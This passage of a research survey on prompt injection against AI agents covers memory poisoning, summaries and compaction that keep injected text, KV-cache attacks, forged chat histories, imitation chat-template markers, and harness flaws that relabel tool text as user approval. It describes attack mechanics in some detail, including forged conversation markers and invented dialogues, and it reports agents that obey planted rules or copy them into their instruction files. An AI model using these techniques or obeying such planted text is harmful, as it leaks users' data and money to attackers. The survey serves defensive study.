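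MPBench shows a similar contrast. Hermes, which copies its memory into the operator's instructions at the start of each session, acted on 64.70% of the hostile entries it had saved, compared with 17.40% for OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues report that OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool, but *Your Agent, Their Asset* describes it as loading every persistent file. The two accounts may refer to different versions of OpenClaw or different parts of its storage. The agents also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to Hermes always loading its memory.

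Searched stores vary widely in how often they return hostile text. In MemoryDojo's single-domain runs, the text came back in anywhere from 33.43% of later tasks with Graphiti to 89.84% with A-MEM. Yang and colleagues examined one Graphiti run in which the store held the instruction word for word. Graphiti's search returns relationships it has extracted from the sessions, and the relationships it returned in that run omitted the instruction.

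If an agent loads a saved hostile instruction and obeys it, the record of that session also goes into memory, and later searches may find this new copy. In the MemoryDojo sessions where hostile text came back, between 18% and 40% included one of these newer entries, depending on the system. In those cases, deleting the original note would not have been enough to remove the hostile text.

Memory poisoning is less likely to succeed when the memory also contains legitimate entries. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant for hospital records whose users share one memory. The attacker was an ordinary user who tried to make the agent confuse one patient with another. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was initially empty, and 6.67% of the time when it already held six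 legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient.

That result is mainly of historical interest, since it comes from testing an old model on one pair of patients and one question. The rate went back up to 38% when the agent retrieved ten memories instead of three. By then the store held six legitimate entries and four hostile ones, so the agent retrieved all of them.

MemoryDojo supports the general idea with a much fuller store. Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 earlier conversations, some 500 messages, before the attack began. With Letta, the share of later tasks in which hostile text came back fell from 55.66% to 7.94%, and that text never changed what the agent did. Memora was far less resistant, and the attack still succeeded at least once in 45.16% of its runs. An agent with a long history is safer on average than a new one, but the history is not a reliable defence.

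Intervening sessions reduced the effect only modestly. Using Claude Code, Wang and colleagues inserted up to four unrelated work sessions between the exposure and the test. The share of all cases in which the agent followed the rule fell from 35% to 30% with GPT-5 and from 25% to 20% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Whether the agent acts on it

The rates for whole attacks make the benchmarks easier to compare. Xie and colleagues report theirs directly. For the other two benchmarks in the table, the last column combines the published rates or counts.

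| Source | Agent | Saved | Acted on, if saved | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | OpenClaw-like, five models | 77.4% | about 54% | 41.9% |
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.40% | about 5% |
| Dash and colleagues | Hermes | 66.67% | 64.70% | about 43% |
| Wang and colleagues, outside content only | OpenClaw and Claude Code | 75–92% | 59–76% | 49–63% |

MemHarmBench's headline figure of 59% to 76% leaves out every run where the agent didn't save the rule. Including those runs would lower the figure only slightly, because the set-up made saving so likely. The correction is much larger for OpenClaw in MPBench, where the 50.46% average is roughly ten times OpenClaw's chance of a successful attack.

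The benchmarks also produced different results for false facts, which were most effective in XSPI-Bench. In MPBench, plain false statements were among the least effective entries once saved, at 5.93% on OpenClaw and 42.12% on Hermes. The two benchmarks probably measure different things. In XSPI-Bench, the attack succeeds if the agent relies on the false information. MPBench presents an instruction as information, for example that staff should re-enter their passwords on a certain website, and the attack succeeds only if the agent passes the instruction on or carries it out.

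Successful attacks are often not visible in the agent's work. For example, an expense summary with the wrong recipient looks like any other. In 55.71% of the MemHarmBench runs where the agent had saved a rule from outside content, it followed the rule, finished the user's task and showed no odd behaviour.

MemoryDojo measures success over a whole run of later tasks, so its results can also be compared with the repeated-chances formula. With A-MEM and an ordinary, untuned attack, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 21.02% of later tasks. A single-domain run has about eight later tasks on average, and for a run of that length the formula predicts an 83% chance of at least one success. In fact, 45.70% of runs had one. The gap is larger for Letta, where the attack succeeded in 15.30% of later tasks. The formula predicts at least one success in 72% of runs, but the measured figure was 16.67%,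 so an attack that worked at all must have worked in most of the tasks that followed. As with repeated attempts, the formula overstates the chance of at least one success, but it also understates how many tasks are affected in the runs where the attack works.

These figures are for an attacker who writes one instruction without testing it. When Yang and colleagues had a model refine the wording against each memory system, the share of runs with at least one success rose from 15–46% to 30–71%.

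Gadgil and colleagues tested this last stage on its own by planting the text themselves. They planted three rules, each in the file where it would look most natural. The first, in the always-loaded instructions, was to add code that prints the user's private key. The second, in a file of coding preferences, was to use a software package with known vulnerabilities. The third was to recommend a particular credit card. The share of trials in which the agent complied was as follows.

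| Model | Print private key | Install vulnerable package | Recommend card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models always refused the obviously malicious rule but usually installed the package, which looked like a normal project requirement. With only ten trials for each combination, small differences mean little. When the researchers repeated the same first session in a longer test, Haiku's rate for the private key was 60%. The table shows that a hostile rule can work from a file the harness never loads automatically. But each goal used a different file, so it's unclear from the table whether always-loaded files are more dangerous than files the agent chooses to open.

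A model can refuse to follow a saved rule and still leave it in the file. Opus 4.7 did this in every trial of the longer test, where the rule told it to print the key. In the card test it warned the user about the rule and offered to delete it. That is reasonable, but the rule stays if the user doesn't answer, and a later session with a weaker model may follow it. GPT-5.2 did worse in one case that Gadgil and colleagues describe. It never ran the installation, but it moved the requirement into its always-loaded instruction file.

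An agent's own output can also reinforce the attack. Haiku's rate for the private key rose from 60% in the first session to 100% in a later one. By then the project contained a file with the key-printing code, and the researchers think this made the rule look like an established convention.

Some hostile memory files have almost no effect. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, 2026) tested always-loaded files that told coding agents to leave out defensive checks, presenting this either as good practice or as a firm demand. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with two open models, were run on 36 programming tasks. The share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. If each agent did each task once, the largest changes amount to two or three tasks. A general instruction to write weaker code may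 be too vague to change much, whereas the rules in *Bad Memory* asked for a specific line of code or a specific package. Even agents that flagged the file as an attack did not reliably write secure code.

### Hostile text in workspace files

Some models that resist ordinary injection seem to fail badly when the hostile text is spread across the files they work with. The main evidence comes from ClawTrojan, a benchmark that Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*. Its 339 attacks and 23 harmless controls are set in a simulated OpenClaw workspace. Each attack consists of several steps that look innocent individually. For example, a project note might require a "diagnostic block" in every release report, and a settings file might later define that block as text from the user's private notes.

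GPT-5.4 did what the attacker wanted in 95.5% of the steps, and at every step in 89.1% of the attacks. GLM-5.1 did so in 90.1% of the steps and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 88.0%. When Tan and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 attacks from AgentDojo and from InjecAgent, another benchmark of single-session injection, none succeeded.

People describe the paper's results accurately, but its comparison of ClawTrojan with AgentDojo and InjecAgent is uneven. The researchers tested each ClawTrojan attack on GPT-5.4 before accepting it and repaired any that didn't produce the expected result, which partly accounts for the high success rate on that model. The AgentDojo and InjecAgent attacks were not tuned this way, have been public since 2024, and were run only in small numbers. A fair test would put the same effort into tuning single-session attacks against GPT-5.4. The results for the other two models are more informative,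 because both failed nearly as often even though GLM-5.1 was used only for a lighter check during construction and the paper mentions no check with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The 95.5% also doesn't measure how often an attack gets all the way from a web page to later harm. Every step starts from a prepared copy of the workspace, with any hostile text for that step already in place, so later steps don't depend on what the agent saved in earlier ones. ClawTrojan shows that current models readily follow plausible rules in project files, which agrees with the package test in *Bad Memory*. This result doesn't show how often such rules get into the files.

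### Use outside research

In 2026 Cisco's researchers disclosed an attack on Claude Code known as MemoryTrap. As Gadgil and colleagues describe it, a malicious package from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, altered Claude Code's global memory files and a hook that runs whenever the user submits a prompt. The change affected every project and survived a reboot. Anthropic blocked this method of attack in version 2.1.50.

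Unlike most of the attacks above, MemoryTrap didn't have to trick a model into saving anything, because the package's own code edited the memory files. An attacker who can run code on the user's computer can do plenty of other damage, but a user may never think to check for an attack hidden in memory, and its effect can continue after the package is removed.

Criminals have used a similar approach. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security firm Snyk on ToxicSkills, a campaign that spread malicious add-ons through ClawHub, a public collection of skills for agents. The add-ons changed the files that store agents' memory and basic character, so that the attack would persist. Yang and colleagues cite further reports from 2026, including one by Microsoft on companies or individuals manipulating assistants' memory for profit and one by Socket on a campaign to steal cryptocurrency through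 34 software packages.

The cases involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock that Dash and colleagues list as "real-world incidents" are weaker evidence. Both appear to be demonstrations by security researchers, which show that an attack on a commercial product was possible but not that anyone suffered one.

Attackers do tamper with agents' memory. The best-described campaign used add-ons that users installed themselves, so it didn't depend on an agent saving a stranger's text from a web page or an email. Benchmark results differ most on how often agents save such text, and none of these reports includes a success rate for that slower route in ordinary use.

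## How much injected text a summary removes

A summary could protect an agent by leaving out the attacker's sentence along with other details the task doesn't need, or by rewording it from a command into a harmless remark. But the model that writes the summary has to read the attacker's sentence first, and it is often instructed to keep the kind of text attackers write.

Codex's compaction prompt, which Yang and colleagues reproduce in their paper on context graphs, calls for "constraints, or user preferences" and clear next steps. An Anthropic prompt in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) calls for anything helpful, including the agent's "learnings". A planted sentence about where to send future payments could look like any of these, so a summariser that follows its instructions well may keep it.

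### Summarising before saving to memory

The most direct comparison is a test of long-term memory in *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used a framework called MemFlow to save the same hostile instruction with and without a summariser. The agent has pairs of tools that do the same job, one labelled "safe" and the other "risky", and its instructions tell it to prefer the safe one. In the first session, the attacker's text instructs the agent to store a lasting preference for the risky tool. The researchers then clear the conversation, keep the memory, and give the agent an ordinary task such as drafting an email. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the risky tool first, which agents with nothing hostile in memory never did.

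The comparison used 36 tools from LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents. In one condition the preference went straight into memory, and in the other a model summarized the session first.

| Model | Saved directly | Saved through a summary | Acted on, if saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 63.9% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 61.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 63.9% | 100% |

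The summariser stopped a little over a third of the attacks, all by leaving the instruction out. Whenever some version of the instruction reached memory, the agent obeyed it, so the rewording made no measurable difference.

Xu and colleagues also put 100 harmless memories beside the hostile one, without a summariser. The attack still succeeded in 91.7% of cases with GPT-5 mini, 94.4% with Claude and 100% with Gemini. A fuller memory had a much larger effect on Letta in MemoryDojo, probably because MemFlow's standard prompt gives the agent the stored preference on a line of its own, where other memories hardly compete with it.

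The 100% in the table's last column probably overstates the danger. Under MemFlow's base prompt, the agent is supposed to follow the user's stored preference, and the risky tool is only a working copy with a warning in its description. Using it could be a reasonable attempt to respect the user's choice.

The middle column is harder to interpret. The attacker's text openly asks the agent to remember a preference, which a summariser is supposed to keep, so a sentence buried in a web page might survive less often. But nobody adjusted the wording to get past the summariser, as a real attacker could. The summariser stopped the attack in exactly 13 of the 36 cases with each model, which suggests its instructions mattered more than the model. Xu and colleagues don't publish those instructions, and they tested summarising with only one kind of attack and one toolkit.

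### What compaction summaries keep

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, show how much those instructions matter. They collected 18 compaction prompts from 11 harnesses and ran them on the same AgentDojo transcripts, each containing an injection. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries. The researchers then checked whether the attacker's account number, email address or web address was still there. These are some of the results for the banking tasks, with 40 summaries per prompt:

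| Compaction prompt | Summaries that kept the attacker's account |
|---|---|
| Cline | 8% |
| Codex | 25% |
| Gemini CLI | 50% |
| Claude Code, default | 65% |
| Goose | 70% |
| Claude Code, version with a 2,000-word limit | 85% |

In a larger pool of 1,472 summaries, which also covered prompts that Fei and colleagues wrote themselves, 62% dropped the attacker's identifier. That figure is close to an average over very different products, so it is a poor guide to any one of them.

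Summaries written with the word-limit prompt kept the account most often, probably because these transcripts were short enough that the limit rarely forced the model to cut anything. To test longer sessions, Fei and colleagues added up to 64 harmless tool calls before or after the hostile item. With the word limit, the share of summaries that kept the account fell from 80% to 50% when the hostile item came first, and to 30% when it came last. With Claude Code's default prompt, the share stayed at 60% when the item came first and rose to 100% when it came last. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but there is no sign that a long session reliably keeps an injection out of the summary.

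Newer models remove less of the injected text. With Claude Code's default prompt, GPT-4o-mini kept the attacker's account number in 26 of 40 banking summaries, GPT-5.4-mini in 39 and GPT-5.5 in all 40. In live Claude Code sessions running Claude Opus 5.5, the summary kept it in 19 of 20. These models summarise more thoroughly, so they keep more details, including the attacker's account number.

The newer models are better at warning later readers about injected text that remains in a summary. Across three AgentDojo settings, the two GPT-5 models kept the attacker's identifier in 220 summaries and flagged it in 219 of them, with words such as "suspicious" or "injection". Claude Code recorded the injected command as something the agent had declined to do.

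The warnings mostly disappeared when the attacker wrote plain data instead of a command. Fei and colleagues tried ordinary business prose, a bare account field, and a notice stating an account number. GPT-5.4-mini kept the account in 38 of 48 summaries and flagged it once. GPT-5.5 kept it in all 48 and flagged it 10 times. The researchers explain that an injected command stands out because genuine records rarely give the reader orders. They also prove that if an attacker copies the format and typical values of genuine records, no process that works from the text alone can treat the forgery differently. In the invoice example, the summariser cannot tell from the text that 9035 is the thief's account.

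Even a summary that drops the attacker's account may not end the attack, because the hostile web page or file still exists. Fei and colleagues reran an agent after compaction in cases where the summary had lost the account but the agent's permissions still allowed the transfer. The agent sent the money in 26 of 80 runs, each time after rereading the hostile item. When the summary had kept the account and the permissions listed it, the agent sent the money in 21 of 40 runs. Removing the account from the summary therefore reduced the risk but left much of it. An agent is especially likely to reread its sources if the summary has also lost details the agent needs.

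Fei and colleagues also compared summaries with the full transcript, using 40 attacked tasks. Agents with the full transcript carried out 2 of the attacker's actions and completed 27 of the user's tasks. When the summary appeared as a tool result, agents carried out none of the attacker's actions but completed only 18 tasks, a third fewer. When the harness presented the summary as a message from the user, as Claude Code does, they carried out 7 of the attacker's actions and completed 9 tasks. These figures don't isolate the effect of summarising, because the permission system read different text in each condition and treated the summary as the user's own request when it was presented as a user message.

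A summary can also add instructions that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied two small open models with no attacker present. The record didn't support a restriction stated in 1.2% to 2.4% of their summaries, or a permission stated in 0.1% to 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because Chu checked only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged.

### Rewording without shortening

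A summary both omits and rewords text, so it is hard to tell how much each change helps to remove injected text. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested rewording almost by itself in *INFUSE*, a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line. In one defence, the agent's own model paraphrases every file and command output before the agent sees it. The model must produce "neutral, factual information only" and leave code, file paths and numbers unchanged.

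The researchers tested this with five models, on tasks chosen because attacks on them often worked. The average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 41.9%. Prompting the agent to ignore instructions in anything it read, and reminding it after every step, lowered the rate to 14.3%.

Paraphrasing seemed to raise the attack success rate for two of the models, by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 for Qwen2.5-14B. These increases may not be real, because the undefended runs for both models covered up to ten tasks while the paraphrased runs covered only seven. Those seven include the four tasks on which attacks worked best across the benchmark, so the comparison is biased against paraphrasing. For the same reason, the average benefit of paraphrasing is probably somewhat larger than the published figure. The prompt-based defence was run on the same seven tasks for these models, so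 its lead over paraphrasing is more reliable.

Paraphrasing may do so little because it can remove a command's tone but keep its content. For example, an order to install a package becomes a statement that the project requires the package, and the agent installs it to finish its task. Some attacks might benefit from this change, since planted facts worked better in XSPI-Bench than attempts to change an action.

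### Attacks on the summariser itself

An attacker can also target the model that writes the summary. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) studied this in *Poisoning the Watchtower* using security logs, a company's records of network traffic and login attempts. Attackers control parts of these logs, such as the web address they request, and can hide text there for a model to read. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini such logs and asked it to label each entry as benign, suspicious or malicious, summarise it, or recommend a response.

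They tried four types of hidden text. Two had a substantial effect on labelling and summarising. One imitated the end of the log followed by a verdict, and the other was written as if it came from someone in authority. Each figure below is the share of 120 malicious entries for which the attack succeeded.

| Hidden text | Job | Plain prompt | Restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake end of log and verdict | Labelling | 17% | 16% |
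| Fake end of log and verdict | Summarising | 96% | 38% |
| False claim of authority | Labelling | 68% | 33% |
| False claim of authority | Summarising | 49% | 24% |

Summarising was far more vulnerable than labelling to the fake ending, but less vulnerable to the false claim of authority. Averaged over all four types of text, the rates with a plain prompt were 38% for summarising and 21% for labelling. With restricted output, which forced the model to answer in a fixed form, they were 16% and 12%. Pandey and Bhujang call summarising the most vulnerable task, which is true on average, but largely because of the fake ending.

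The standard for a successful attack is also looser for summaries than for labels. A label has to be "benign", whereas a summary only has to leave out the intrusion or play it down. None of the summaries behind the 96% figure gave an explicit benign label, so a monitor that checked for one would have missed them all. The looser standard alone can't explain the result, because the same model, judged by the same standard, never produced a bad summary when the hidden text imitated encoded data. The study used one old model and synthetic logs, and each summary covered a single entry, not a long agent history.

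Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) describes a similar trick against a commercial product. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents on Amazon's cloud. When a session ends, Bedrock uses a model to summarise it and stores the summary for up to a year. The default instructions tell the model never to forget any detail. In later sessions, Bedrock inserts the summary into the agent's system instructions.

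The attack began when a user asked the assistant to read a web page with hidden text. The text contained a forged marker for the end of the conversation, instructions to the summariser, a forged marker for the start of another conversation, and an invented exchange that repeated the instructions. The two markers made the instructions between them appear to be outside the conversation, where the summariser's own instructions were.

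The assistant answered the user's question about the page normally, because the hidden text targeted a different step. At the end of the session, the summariser recorded the user's travel plans and added the attacker's instructions under a made-up heading about validation. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and sent the details to the attacker's server by hiding them in a web address that it opened.

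Here the summary preserved the attacker's sentence and also moved it from a web page into the system instructions, which models give the most weight. In an ordinary transcript, the harness would at least have labelled it as a tool result.

The demonstration shows this route can work, but Unit 42 reports no success rate, and the researchers left Bedrock's optional protections off. Amazon told them that its filter for prompt attacks prevents the problem. Ordinary code could also remove forged markers before the summariser reads a page, although the instructions between them would remain. Unlike the attacker in MemFlow, Unit 42 knew the summariser's prompt and tailored its text to it. MemFlow's drop of about a third is therefore a poor guide to how well a summary would hold up against an attacker who knows the prompt.

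### Influence that remains after the text is gone

*Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, October 2026) showed that when a system keeps some of the model's earlier computation, an attack can persist even if someone inspecting the summary finds no trace of it in the words.

As a model reads, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token and stores them in a KV cache, so that it can use them to process later tokens without computing them again. A token's keys and values depend on everything the model could see when it read that token. If a hostile image appears early in a conversation, the keys and values for the text after it partly reflect the image. If a system then deletes the image and its cache entries but keeps the entries for the later text, the model can no longer see the image but still uses numbers that the image influenced.

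The attacks used images with changes too small for a person to notice. Each image was meant to make the model behave normally until someone asked a particular question, such as which stock to buy, and then recommend the attacker's choice. An earlier version of this attack never worked once the researchers hid the image from the model, so Dobre and colleagues trained new images to work after being removed from the context. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model, the best of these succeeded about 90% of the time.

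They then tested compaction, in which the model wrote a summary of the conversation and from then on had access only to the system instructions, the summary and later messages. The system kept the keys and values that the model had computed while writing the summary.

- If the image was visible until the summary was finished, the attack succeeded in 89% of conversations on average. The rate was 96% immediately after compaction and 78% after four more exchanges.
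- If the system hid the image after the first exchange, before the model wrote the summary, the attack succeeded in 70%.

The summaries in these cases never stated the attacker's recommendation, because the researchers counted any conversation where it appeared in the summary or an earlier reply as a failure. A person or filter checking a summary for that recommendation would have found nothing.

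Another experiment confirmed that the influence was in the cache rather than the conversation's text. The researchers took conversations produced with a hostile image, kept every word, and recomputed the cache with the original, unaltered image. The attack never worked. When they instead combined an innocent conversation with a cache computed from the hostile image, the attack worked in 57% or 92% of cases, depending on how they had trained the image. These rates cover only cases where the attack had originally worked.

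This matters mainly for systems that delete part of a context and keep the cache for the rest. Researchers are developing such systems because recomputing the cache takes time and can make the model less accurate. Most of the harnesses described so far put the summary into a fresh context as text, so the model computes new keys and values without the hostile input. Dobre and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, but their results with recomputed caches suggest it would stop the attack. The caching Codex relies on should be safe too, because deleting an image makes the server recompute everything after it.

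The attacker also needs full access to the model's internals to train the image, which rules out training directly against closed models. The compaction results somewhat favor the attacker, because the researchers trained three versions of each image and reported the one that did best in the test. They also counted as successes some conversations in which the model's other replies had become worse. When they also required acceptable replies and a coherent summary, the success rates fell from 89% to 64% and from 70% to 57%. The experiments used images and direct changes to the model's internal representation of text. It is still unknown whether an attacker could get the same effect with ordinary words on a web page.

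## How untrusted text comes to be read as the user's words

A history also records who said what. In the invoice example, a sentence approving a new account should count as approval only if the user wrote it, not if it comes from the supplier's web page. An attacker can therefore succeed by corrupting the record of who said it. This can happen when a browser supplies the history, when a tool result imitates a conversation, or when the harness prepares the history for a summary.

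### Histories supplied by the client

A model keeps nothing between calls, so some other part of the system has to store the conversation, and some website chatbots leave that to the visitor's browser. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website. With eight of them, the browser sent earlier messages along with each new one, and the plugin passed them to the model without checking that they were genuine. A visitor could edit the request and add replies that the chatbot never gave. Seven of the eight also accepted forged messages in the system role, which carries the site owner's instructions. None of them showed the owner any sign of the forgery.

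The eight plugins appeared on about 8,000 websites in August 2024. That number comes from traces in the sites' code, so it overstates how many had a working chatbot. When the researchers visited 200 sites that used any of the 17 plugins, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

They then tried to extract the system prompts of live chatbots on 300 sites that used the most popular plugin. Asking directly worked on 1% of the sites, forging a system message on 56%, and forging an assistant message on 55%. The gap isn't entirely due to the forged role, because the forged messages also contained instructions that the direct request lacked.

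A laboratory version used the same instructions in every role. The table gives success rates for five old OpenAI models, with each rate based on 50 runs. The lenient system prompt told the chatbot to act as a sales agent, and the strict one also confined it to that job and prohibited coding.

| Attacker's goal | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
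|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Lenient | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Strict | 60% | 32% | 0% |
| Write computer code | Lenient | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| Write computer code | Strict | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Misuse a notification tool | Lenient | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| Misuse a notification tool | Strict | 60% | 36% | 2% |

The message's role made a large difference, and the strict prompt made up for a wrong role only where the prompt named the forbidden task. But a correct role helps only if the model acts on it. Three Gemini models misused the notification tool every time, even when the request arrived as an ordinary user message.

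Plugins also mislabelled text without any forgery. Seven of the 17 put website text, which could include customer reviews, into the system role. Kaya and colleagues planted a hostile review in a simulated shop and varied only the role in which the chatbot received it. With the lenient prompt, the attack worked in an average of 13% of runs across 11 models when the review arrived as a tool result, and 31% when it arrived as a user message.

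### Server-side storage and signatures

The simplest remedy for forged histories is to keep the conversation on the server, so that the browser sends only the new message. Alternatively, the browser can keep the history and the server can sign it. The server computes a code from each message and a secret key, and later rejects any message whose code doesn't match. An ordinary hash (a short fingerprint of the text) isn't enough, because a visitor who changed a message could compute a new hash. The signature also has to cover the order of the messages and the conversation they belong to. Otherwise a visitor could delete genuine messages or copy them in from another chat.

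Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, recommend the same two remedies against a related attack, in which the user is the attacker and invents an earlier reply where the model offered to provide forbidden information. The attack worked on almost every model they tried, on at least some topics. They point out that storing every user's chats is expensive and consider signatures more scalable. Neither remedy protects a model that people run on their own computers, because those people control everything it reads. In that case, the model itself would have to reject unsigned history.

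Some software also edits histories for good reasons. Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to the plugin developers in October 2024. By December, the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half the affected sites, had moved its message handling to the server. The developer of the second most popular plugin replied that some workflows rely on changing messages. That plugin began logging a warning but still accepted forged histories.

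Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested an integrity check for histories stored on a server. Their software saved a hash of the history after every turn and recomputed it before the next. The check caught all 126 altered histories for each model, with no false alarms. This mainly confirms that the software worked, because changing even one character of the history changes the hash.

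The same researchers summarize the method's limit as "Integrity is not truth". A signature shows that the history is the one the system stored, but the system can store a false statement. If the agent read the supplier's web page while the attacker's sentence was on it, the signed history contains that sentence too. A signature also doesn't stop a user from typing an invented conversation into a single ordinary message, an approach that *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) describes.

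### Tool results that imitate a conversation

A chat template is the format of the special markers that show where each message in a model's input starts and which role it has. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026) put imitations of these markers into tool results, so that part of a bank record, for example, looked to the model like new messages from the operator and the user. The harness still correctly recorded all of this text as part of one tool result.

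They also tried a longer version containing an invented seven-turn conversation, in which a "user" explains why the attacker's action is necessary and the "assistant" agrees to it. This brings gradual persuasion, which normally takes several exchanges, into a single tool result. These are the average attack success rates for six open models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent:

| Hostile text in the tool result | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
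|---|---|---|
| Command in plain text | 5.18% | 15.13% |
| Command with imitation markers | 32.05% | 45.90% |
| Invented conversation in plain text | 20.0% | 7.7% |
| Invented conversation with imitation markers | 39.0% | 52.33% |

On InjecAgent, the invented conversation did worse than a simple command until the researchers added the markers, so persuasion alone doesn't explain its success. On AgentDojo, adding the conversation to the markers raised the average success rate but lowered the rate for two of the six models, including Kimi-K2, where it fell from 29.3% to 13.9%.

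The markers' effect also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On InjecAgent, they raised the success rate of a simple command from 0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2 was less affected because its template separates roles only lightly, so text in that format has less authority. None of the nine models in the study is current.

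A user might notice some of these attacks, because the agent often failed to complete the user's task. Kimi-K2 completed 71.5% of user tasks on AgentDojo when the attacker used a plain command and 35.0% when the command had imitation markers.

Imitated markers can work without exactly matching the model's own. The templates of closed models are secret, so Chang and colleagues attacked three of these models with templates from open ones. On AgentDojo, the best of seven templates raised the success rate from 6.4% to 40.1% for GPT-4o, but only from 8.2% to 10.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In another test, they randomly altered 10% of the characters in the markers, and the attacks still did better than plain text on all three models they tried. Deleting exact copies of the markers from tool results would therefore miss some attacks.

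Role-confusion research by Ye and colleagues helps explain why text only has to roughly resemble the user's to be read as theirs, since a model may identify speakers largely by how they sound. In four open models, text in the style of a user still registered internally as mostly user text when it was labeled as a tool result. The researchers then made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file, keeping the command the same and changing only the text around it. The agent followed the command 2% of the time when it registered least as the user's words and 70% of the time when it registered most.

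Models can also mistake untrusted text for their own reasoning. Ye and colleagues hid a command in a web page that an agent was summarising, and it worked no more than 2% of the time on most of the models. When they added invented reasoning in the model's own style, the rate was 56% to 70%. In a separate chat experiment, rewriting such reasoning in a different style without changing the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

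Defences that depend on recognising an attack have trouble with both kinds of imitation. Chang and colleagues tried warning the agent about instructions in tool results, marking where the data began and ended, and repeating the user's request. With any of these defences in place, attacks using imitation markers still succeeded more often than a plain-text attack with no defence. The defences were therefore inadequate, but this comparison doesn't measure how much they helped, because the plain-text attack was much weaker to begin with. Detection software reduced the success rate, but it removed the entire tool result whenever it flagged anything, which often left the agent unable to finish the user's task.

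Giovanny and colleagues found a similar limit in filters that detect an override by its form. With a filter in place, the model never accepted a false statement when the instruction to accept it had the expected form. When they reworded the instruction to avoid that form, the model accepted the statement 47.7% to 49.5% of the time, about as often as with no filter.

### Compaction that turns roles into text

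A harness can keep a correct record of the speakers throughout a session and then destroy it during compaction. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, examined nine coding harnesses and found that five of them (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) prepare the history for summarising in a way that allows this:

1. The harness holds the conversation as typed messages. Each has a role field, which the text of the message cannot change.
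2. To get a summary, the harness joins the messages into one long string and puts a plain-text label in front of each, such as the word "User" or "Tool result" in brackets.
3. It copies the text of each message unchanged. If a web page contains a line that begins with the user's label, the string now appears to contain another message from the user.
4. The summarising model sees only the string and records the line among the user's instructions.
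5. The harness discards the old messages and gives the summary to the agent as a message from the user.

The summarising model could not easily avoid this mistake, because its job is to record the user's instructions and the line is labelled as the user's. Prompt injection in general has no clean fix like the one for SQL injection. This flaw is much closer to SQL injection, because ordinary code mixes trusted labels with untrusted text and could be written to keep them apart.

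Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue keep each message labeled by type when they request a summary. Codex, for example, adds its request to the end of the history as another user message, according to Yang and colleagues' paper on context graphs.

Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in all nine harnesses, worded as the user's standing permission to run a setup script without asking again. Three models each wrote five summaries per harness, and another model judged whether each summary presented the permission as the user's own.

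| Harness | History given to the summariser | Approval attributed to the user |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | One labelled string | 15 of 15 each |
| OpenHands | One labelled string | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | One labelled string | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Typed messages | 0 of 15 each |

The misattribution rate was 87% to 100% in the harnesses that flatten the history and 0% in those that keep roles typed. Summaries in the typed harnesses often kept the approval, but described it as something the agent had read in a document.

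Harnesses also use different summary prompts, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that flattening is the cause. Two other results support that explanation. With pi's prompt, summaries attributed the approval to the user 87% of the time when it had a forged label and 6% when the same words had none. When Dabirsiaghi ran Gemini CLI's prompt on a flattened history, which Gemini CLI itself doesn't use, the summaries misattributed 69% of the labelled approvals. Codex is weaker evidence for typed roles because its summaries have no separate place for the user's instructions. An earlier scoring method gave it a misattribution rate of 0% even on a flattened history.

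Longer sessions didn't prevent the false attribution. With pi, it appeared in all three summaries at each of seven session sizes, from about 2,800 to about 908,000 tokens. Further compaction didn't remove it either. In a test of five successive compactions, pi's misattribution rate was 67% after each one.

### From a false approval to an action

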